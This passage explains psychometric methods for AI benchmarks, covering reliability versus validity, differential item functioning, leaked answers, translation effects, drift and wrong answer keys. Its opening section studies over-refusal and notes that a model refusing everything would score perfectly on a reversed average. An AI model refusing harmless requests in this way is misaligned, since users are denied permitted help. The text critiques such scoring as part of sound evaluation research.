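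Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusals of harmful requests, and abilities on them correlated at 0.89. Models with higher ability on these two tended to have lower ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answers to harmless requests that look harmful. The correlations were −0.77 and −0.67.

Averaging the three cancels much of the variance. If each has a variance of 1, their average has a variance of

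(3 + 2 × (0.89 − 0.77 − 0.67)) / 9 = 0.21

If the evaluator reverses OR-Bench-Hard, so that a refusal scores higher on all three, the variance rises to 0.85. The measurement error stays the same, so reliability goes up. In the study, the ranking from 25 adaptively chosen items correlated with the full ranking at 0.79 for the plain average and 0.96 for the average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed.

The reversed average measures strictness more precisely, but it is a worse measure of safe and useful behaviour because it rewards an AI model for refusing harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The plain average penalizes needless refusals, but a model that refused everything would still score 67% because two of the three benchmarks reward refusals. Someone who wants models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones would do better to publish two scores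 than to choose the more reliable average. Validity is whether a score supports the meaning people give it, and here a change that improves reliability reduces validity.

### Whether benchmarks with the same label agree

Developers name a benchmark after what they want it to measure. Desai and colleagues tested whether such names are accurate by grouping their 56 benchmarks under 11 concepts, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal. If they are, benchmarks for the same concept should rank AI models similarly (convergence), and rankings from benchmarks for different concepts should agree less (discrimination). After removing eight benchmarks with saturated or distorted scores, they compared the rankings on the remaining 48.

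Capability benchmarks correlated with each other, but often as strongly with benchmarks for a different capability as with those for the same one. Benchmarks for safety concepts such as bias and refusal often correlated only weakly with others under the same label, and many of the correlations were close to zero or negative.

A second test used the individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted one Rasch model with a shared ability and another with separate abilities, and compared how well each predicted held-out answers. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a wrong one.

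| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

A single ability described a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark about as well as it described two reasoning benchmarks. The case for separate abilities was strongest for refusal and over-refusal, which is consistent with the negative correlations that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found in different data.

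The scoring method also affected the rankings. When Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and a score format, format had twice the effect of concept (0.275 against 0.138). Benchmarks with free-text answers and an AI judge largely formed their own group. An evaluator who finds two factors in a set of benchmarks should therefore check whether they reflect two abilities or two scoring methods.

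Some benchmarks' labels did not seem to match what they measured. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with accuracy on reasoning benchmarks than with accuracy on other bias benchmarks. Many BBQ questions describe an ambiguous situation in which the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. An AI model may get such a question wrong because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

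The finding on knowledge and reasoning doesn't prove that they are the same ability. The AI models with known sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the general factor. The results held for AI models released before and after October 2024, but each group may still have mixed weak and strong ones. Repeating the comparison among AI models of similar overall strength would be a better test. The weak agreement among safety benchmarks is harder to attribute to the mix of AI models tested, because a wide range of general ability tends to strengthen correlations between benchmarks that depend on it.

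### Single capability indices

Some researchers combine many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula resembles the 2PL, with whole benchmarks in place of items:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's overall capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method. The method can compare AI models that took different benchmarks, as long as overlapping results link those benchmarks, so it can track progress for longer than any one benchmark remains useful.

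Ho and colleagues write that a single number cannot fully describe an AI model's capabilities, and that they chose one for simplicity. That number predicts most scores fairly well, with an average R-squared of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors show some specialization. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

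They also warn that the index depends on how developers divide questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles the weight of its questions, even though the questions and answers haven't changed. A plain average of the two halves in the example at the start of the section shows the effect. Model A leads by 80% to 79%. If the instruction items become two benchmarks with the same accuracies as before, A's average is (88 + 72 + 72) / 3 = 77.3% and B's is (76 + 82 + 82) / 3 = 80%, so B leads.

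Ho and colleagues suggest using results on individual questions to avoid this problem. Splitting a benchmark would then make no difference, but a benchmark with 14,000 questions could dominate one with 500. Either way, the index gives more weight to subjects with more benchmarks or more questions. Ho and colleagues think their own collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

A different choice of benchmarks could easily reorder the top AI models, but it is unlikely to reverse several years of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, while the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other.

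### Scales based on what tasks demand

Factor analysis infers abilities from the way scores vary together, so its results change with the AI models and benchmarks in the sample. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in April 2026, starts from the tasks instead. Its method, ADeLe, uses 18 rubrics to rate what each task requires. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the required abilities include reasoning and domain knowledge, and the method links an AI model's successes and failures to these demands. This produces a profile of the model's abilities, which an evaluator can use to predict its success on new tasks.

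A rubric for reasoning means the same thing whether the AI models are all strong or range from weak to strong. Two abilities can have separate scales even if they correlate almost perfectly in the population, as the two MMLU abilities did. The ratings can also show that a benchmark labelled as a test of reasoning mostly demands knowledge, even if no AI model is yet good at one and bad at the other.

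The approach replaces assumptions about the population with assumptions about the rubrics. The rubrics' designers have to decide which abilities to include, and errors in the automated ratings can distort every profile. If tasks that demand a lot of reasoning nearly always demand a lot of knowledge too, it is hard to tell which one an AI model lacked when it failed.

Separate scales would put model A ahead in mathematics and model B ahead in instruction following, and an evaluator could report a PRMSE for each scale. A buyer who needs a single ranking still has to choose how to weight the two scales. A company that wants a model to fill in forms can reasonably rank A and B differently from one that wants help with proofs.

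## Whether items work the same way for every AI model

Suppose the answers to 100 of a benchmark's 500 items leaked onto the web, and half of the AI models on the leaderboard trained on them. On those 100 items, a model that saw the answers will do better than an equally able model that didn't. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF): an item is easier for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal ability. The 2PL model rules it out, because each item has the same difficulty and discrimination for every AI model. We can allow for DIF by adding a term for the group:

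P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a(θ − b) + δ)))

Here δ is the group's advantage on the item. If an item has discrimination 1 and difficulty 0, an AI model of ability 0 has a 50% chance of success when δ is 0 and a 73% chance when δ is 1.

Only differences between items can reveal DIF. If every answer in the benchmark had leaked to one group of models, that group's advantage would be the same on every item and would look like higher ability. An analyst therefore has to assume that some items, called anchors, work the same way for every group, or that the advantages average out in some way.

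### How a leak can raise reliability

In the leading group of AI models from the earlier examples, true accuracies average 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each model has the same chance of correctly answering every item it hasn't seen. The models that trained on the leaked answers get all of the 100 leaked items right, which raises their accuracy by 6 points on average. Whether a model saw the answers is unrelated to its ability.

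| | No leak | Leak to half of the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true scores | 0.00090 | 0.00164 |
| Error variance | 0.00042 | 0.00038 |
| Reliability | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Squared correlation between score and ability | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Random pairs in the wrong order | 19% | 30% |

Reliability rises because the advantage recurs every time a model takes the test, so it counts as true score. Alpha rises too, from 0.68 to 0.81. Putting 0.81 into the misordering formula gives 14% of pairs in the wrong order, less than half the actual share. Most of the extra misordering is in pairs where only one model saw the answers, and 40% of those pairs are in the wrong order.

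Comparing split halves would not reveal the problem, because both halves contain leaked items. A PRMSE would not reveal it either, because the fitted ability would combine skill with exposure to the leak.

Items can work differently for different models even when nobody cheats. For example, if two companies train equally able models on different textbooks, each model will be more likely than the other to answer some items correctly.

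### Near ties between model families

Zheng and Yang tested whether DIF between families of AI models affects rankings, on the five benchmarks for which they compared alphas. They sorted open models into five families by name (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) and recorded each model's owner, meaning the account that uploaded it. They then split the owners into two halves and took these steps:

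1. In one half, fit a response model with many abilities and no information about families, so that ordinary differences in skill count as little as possible towards DIF.
2. Estimate each family's remaining advantage on each item, and measure the gap between the most and least favoured families.
3. Within each subject and band of difficulty, keep the half of the items with the smallest gaps. Weight them so that every subject and band counts as much as it does in the full benchmark.
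4. Score models from the other half of the owners on these low-DIF items, using one model per owner and family. Then swap the halves and repeat.

The two halves share no owners, so the models being ranked did not affect which items were used to rank them. Any shorter test reorders some models by chance, so Zheng and Yang also drew 1,000 random subsets of each benchmark, with the same number of items from every subject and band.

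Ranking the models on only the low-DIF items barely changed the overall order. Kendall's τ between this ranking and the full benchmark's was between 0.900 and 0.948, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order. Near ties were much less stable, as the table shows for pairs with different owners whose full scores were at most one percentage point apart. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

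| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs from different families | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random subsets | Excess, different families | Excess, same family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 points | 10.5 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 points | 10.2 points |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 points | 10.3 points |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 points | 10.2 points |
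| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 points | −0.8 points |

When two models were within one point of each other on the full MMLU-Pro benchmark, the leader also led on the low-DIF half only slightly more than half the time. On the first four benchmarks, the low-DIF items reversed more near ties than any of the 1,000 random subsets did. This excess remained when any one family was removed, and when the random subsets were matched for discrimination. It also extended to wider gaps. Among MMLU-Pro pairs up to five points apart, 23.6% reversed on the low-DIF items, compared with 4.5% on random subsets.

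WinoGrande showed no excess, but its items may still have DIF, since the same items tended to favour the same families in both halves of the owners. WinoGrande has only 1,267 items, so a one-point gap is about 13 answers, and a random half of the items already reverses a third of the near ties. That much noise could easily hide an effect of DIF.

These results do not prove that the benchmarks are biased towards particular families. Two Llama models share any advantage Llama has on an item, yet near ties within a family also reversed about 10 points more often on the low-DIF items than on random subsets. On BIG-Bench Hard, that accounts for more than half of the excess. The low-DIF items must therefore differ from the rest in some other way as well. The size of the excess also depends on how one adjusts for ability. A different estimation method lowered it to between 7.5 and 23.1 points on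 the four benchmarks.

No model family gained consistently either. Switching to low-DIF items raised the average score of Gemma models by 2.0 points on MMLU but lowered it by 0.5 points on HellaSwag.

The ranking on low-DIF items is not necessarily the right one either. Zheng and Yang also replaced every low-DIF item in MMLU with a partner from the discarded half, and 43.0% of near ties reversed, slightly more than the 40.7% on the low-DIF items. The full score combines parts of the benchmark that often order close pairs differently. The study does establish that the order of such pairs can depend on the choice of items much more than random sampling would suggest. Rank intervals computed by resampling items at random will therefore miss some of this uncertainty.

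### The same items in another language

Translation can change an item's difficulty. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 AI models the mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages and questions from Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, in seven. They fitted a separate Rasch model in each language. To put two languages on a common scale, they anchored the scale on the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranks varied least. They then tested whether the other items were harder or easier than in English.

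On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items showed DIF. The share varied by language, from 34% to 63% on MGSM, where Swahili and Telugu tied for the highest, and from 21% to 69% on MMLU, where Swahili was highest. For the flagged items, the chance of a right answer shifted by about 38 percentage points.

These percentages leave out the anchors, which Dhar and colleagues picked for their stability. If none of the anchors has DIF, the percentages for all items are closer to 36% and 24%. The AI models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and stronger models may be less affected by an awkward translation.

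The groups in this study are language versions, and the same AI models took each version. If a translation makes an item harder for every model by the same amount, all the scores fall but the order hardly changes. This is probably why MGSM rankings were stable despite so much DIF. Half of the items, chosen for their information in one language, reproduced the full ranking in another language with a median correlation of about 0.95. The risk of misranking is greater when a leaderboard compares an AI model tested in English with one tested in Swahili.

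Discriminations carried over between languages less well than difficulties. On MGSM, Kendall's W across 11 languages was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. W is 1 if all languages rank the items identically, and would be about 0.09 if their rankings were unrelated. The 2PL score weights items by their discriminations, so an evaluator should not reuse weights estimated in English for a test in another language.

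### Drift between generations of AI models

An item's difficulty can also change over time, which psychometricians call parameter drift. If 50 of 500 items leak after publication, newer AI models may get 95% of them right instead of 70%, even if they are no more able than older ones. This would raise their overall accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. On the earlier 500-item benchmark, where every item had difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5, someone who kept the original item parameters would overestimate the newer models' ability by 0.08, slightly more than the standard error of 0.07. Drift can also lower newer models' scores, for example when the official answer to a question about current affairs goes out of date.

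The evidence on how much this happens is indirect. *ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built short versions of benchmarks from the results of three-quarters of its AI models and used them to predict the full scores of the rest. The average error was 3.2 points when the short version was built from the weakest three-quarters and 3.0 when it was built from the strongest. If items worked very differently for stronger AI models, we would expect these two errors to differ more. But strength is only a rough stand-in for release date, and an error of 3 points is large compared with the gaps between leading models.

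In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) estimated item parameters for the 820 GIM problems, which require several kinds of reasoning at once. They used 53 configurations, each an AI model at a particular reasoning setting. To check the parameters, they left out each of the 47 published configurations in turn and refitted. The omitted configuration's estimated ability changed by at most 0.063, which shows that no single configuration determines the scale. The check doesn't test for drift, because the other configurations stay in the fit and many of them come from the same generation.

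An evaluator could measure drift directly by fitting the response model separately to older and newer AI models that overlap in ability, using anchor items to align the two scales, and comparing the difficulties of the remaining items. A shift that affected every item equally would still look like a gain in ability.

### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key can make the probability of being marked correct fall as ability rises, which both the 2PL model and the argument for ranking by accuracy rule out. Strong AI models lose the point because they find the correct answer, while weaker ones sometimes gain it by mistakenly choosing the answer listed in the key.

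Suppose that 25 of 500 two-option items have the wrong key. An AI model that knows the right answer to 98% of the questions will lose about 10 points on the correctly keyed items and 24 or 25 on the others, so about 72% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. The score gap between any two AI models shrinks by a tenth, because the stronger one leads on only 475 items and scores lower than the weaker one on the other 25. For the leading group, reliability drops from 0.68 to 0.63. Unlike leaks, wrong keys make a benchmark look less reliable, so a reliability coefficient gives at least some warning of them.

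They also leave traces in the response matrix, such as the negative correlations that *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* uses to find faulty items. Land and Bikel fitted curves instead. They started from a response model that adds an upper limit, d, to the 3PL:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If d is 1, the chance of success rises towards 1 as ability increases, but if d is 0, it falls from c towards 0. Land and Bikel fitted both versions to each of 19,164 items and compared how well each version fit the answers. They had already estimated the models' abilities from items on which stronger models tended to do better, which limited the influence of faulty items on the scale.

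The falling curve fitted better on 874 items (4.6%). After weighing the verdicts of several strong AI models, GPT-5.4 judged that 81% of these items had a wrong key or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the other items. For example, the keyed reply to one item states that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. Some errors came from automatic labelling rules, and newer benchmarks had copied others unchanged from an older one.

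The 81% may be too high because strong AI models both gave the answers that cast doubt on the answer keys and judged whether those keys were wrong. If the models share a misconception, they will disagree with a correct key and then judge it to be wrong. Low success among strong models is a good reason to have a person check an item, but not to delete it automatically.

Many programs force every item's discrimination to be positive, which hides wrongly keyed items. The 2PL model then cannot fit a curve that falls as ability rises, so a wrongly keyed item can only appear very hard or nearly uninformative.

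### Does success rise with ability on single items?

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ranked six AI models by their performance on a benchmark and ran each one 20 times on every item. For each item, they tested whether chance could explain every drop in success rate from a weaker model to a stronger one. They did this with six sizes of Qwen3, six sizes of the older Qwen2.5, and a mixed set from other families.

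| Benchmark | Items flagged, Qwen3 | Items flagged, Qwen2.5 | Items flagged, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| MMLU | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 25% | 26% | 37% |
| PopQA | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| GSM8K | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| MATH | 8% | 4% | 7% |

If stronger AI models were never less likely than weaker ones to answer an item correctly, the test would flag no more than about 5% of items. The rate for GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is far higher on all three lists. Guessing may explain part of the excess. A very weak model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, while a somewhat stronger one may consistently choose a tempting wrong answer. MATH, which asks for worked solutions and so is hard to guess correctly, has low rates of flagged items on all three lists.

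These figures do not mean that half of GPQA is faulty, because an item can fail the test for other reasons. A response model requires success to rise with ability only on average over AI models, whereas Hu and colleagues had one model at each point in the order. If the fifth model doesn't know a fact that the fourth knows, the item fails, and 20 runs are enough to detect quite small gaps. The jump on GSM8K from 4% with Qwen2.5 to 28% with the mixed set supports this explanation, since models from one family probably resemble each other more in what they know, so size puts them in a more consistent order. Hu and colleagues treat a flag only as a reason to review the item.

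The results of Huang and colleagues look much more regular. For 20 AI models on each of four benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, WinoGrande, HellaSwag and MMLU), they used a fitted response model to order the items from easy to hard, then plotted each AI model's success rate along that order. All the curves had much the same shape. Success was high on the easy items, dropped around some level of difficulty and stayed low after that, and the drop came at a higher difficulty for stronger AI models. Huang and colleagues conclude that success rises with ability and that the same order of difficulty applies to all 20 models.

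Their curves, which they judged by eye, are moving averages over many items and would hardly change if 5% of the items had wrong answer keys. Each curve also follows one AI model across items, while the assumption concerns one item across AI models. The two studies are therefore compatible, because success falls steadily with difficulty on average even though many single items depart from the pattern. The regular averages help to explain why ability and accuracy produce such similar overall rankings, but they give little assurance that near ties are ranked correctly, since a few dozen items can decide the order.

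### Time-outs

More reasoning can lower an AI model's score if the software running the test cuts the reasoning off. On GIM, some attempts at high reasoning settings ended in truncated or empty replies. GPT 5.4 had a failure rate of 2.3% at its highest setting, where its average score was slightly lower than at the next setting down. When Patel and colleagues treated the failed attempts as missing instead of wrong, the highest setting ranked above the next one down.

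Time-outs are a source of DIF if they affect some items more than others. On GIM, nearly every AI model used more text on harder problems, so a time limit probably makes the hardest problems even harder for models that reason at length. A more able model could then be less likely to solve an item than a less able model that answers quickly.

A response model can handle missing answers better than a plain average because it accounts for the difficulty of the missing items. But it assumes that time-outs are unrelated to whether the AI model would have solved the problem. If an AI model mostly times out on problems it would have got wrong, dropping those attempts overstates its ability. Patel and colleagues attribute the failures to infrastructure, which would justify leaving them out of a measure of reasoning. For a company that needs an answer within a minute, though, a time-out should count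 as a failure.

These errors matter mainly for close comparisons. Counting every failed attempt as zero lowers an average score by at most the failure rate. Across the published configurations, plain averages correlated at about 0.99 with estimated ability.

### Is DIF just a missing ability?

An item may favour one family because that family is better at something the response model left out. Suppose one company trains its AI models heavily on code. If a benchmark mixes coding and history questions and the response model has a single ability, the coding items will show DIF in that company's favour. The items are sound, and removing them would discard evidence of a real strength. The remedy is to add another ability to the response model.

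This is a serious objection to any simple count of DIF items. Zheng and Yang tried to address it by allowing for between 8 and 128 abilities before they looked for differences between families, and they still found patterns that recurred among new owners. They accept that some differences in capability may remain. They also looked for replacement items with closely matching profiles of required abilities, but found almost none on three of the benchmarks (MMLU, for example, had one pair), so they could not vary DIF while holding capability fixed.

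They also checked whether the high-DIF items had recognizable content in common. Two AI models labelled 250 pairs of items on ten features, such as whether a question needs factual knowledge or formal reasoning, without being shown which item in each pair had high DIF. No feature reliably distinguished the high-DIF items from the others. This counts against a simple explanation, such as one model family being better at mathematics, although narrower skills could still explain the DIF.

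Adding abilities to the response model can't show whether AI models have a real skill or have memorized leaked answers. If the same AI models do unexpectedly well on the same 100 items, an extra ability will fit that pattern equally well in either case. Only new items can reveal the difference, because a real strength in coding should carry over to unpublished coding problems, while memorized answers should not.

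GIM allows this kind of check because it has 615 public problems and 205 private ones. Patel and colleagues estimated each configuration's ability separately on the two sets. The median difference between the two estimates was 0.13, and 5% of the configurations differed by more than about 0.45. All the problems were still private when the AI models took the test, so a leak could not have caused any of these differences.

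Patel and colleagues plan to review any AI model whose two estimates differ by more than twice the standard error of the difference. The typical 95% interval of ±0.05 for the full set implies a standard error of about 0.06 for that difference, which puts the threshold at about 0.12. Roughly half of these configurations would exceed it, although none could have seen the answers. The standard errors are probably too small, partly because they are calculated as if five judges' verdicts on the same reply were independent evidence. A threshold of 0.45 would wrongly flag only about one in twenty uncontaminated configurations, but it would also miss leaks large enough to change the order of neighbouring models on the leaderboard.
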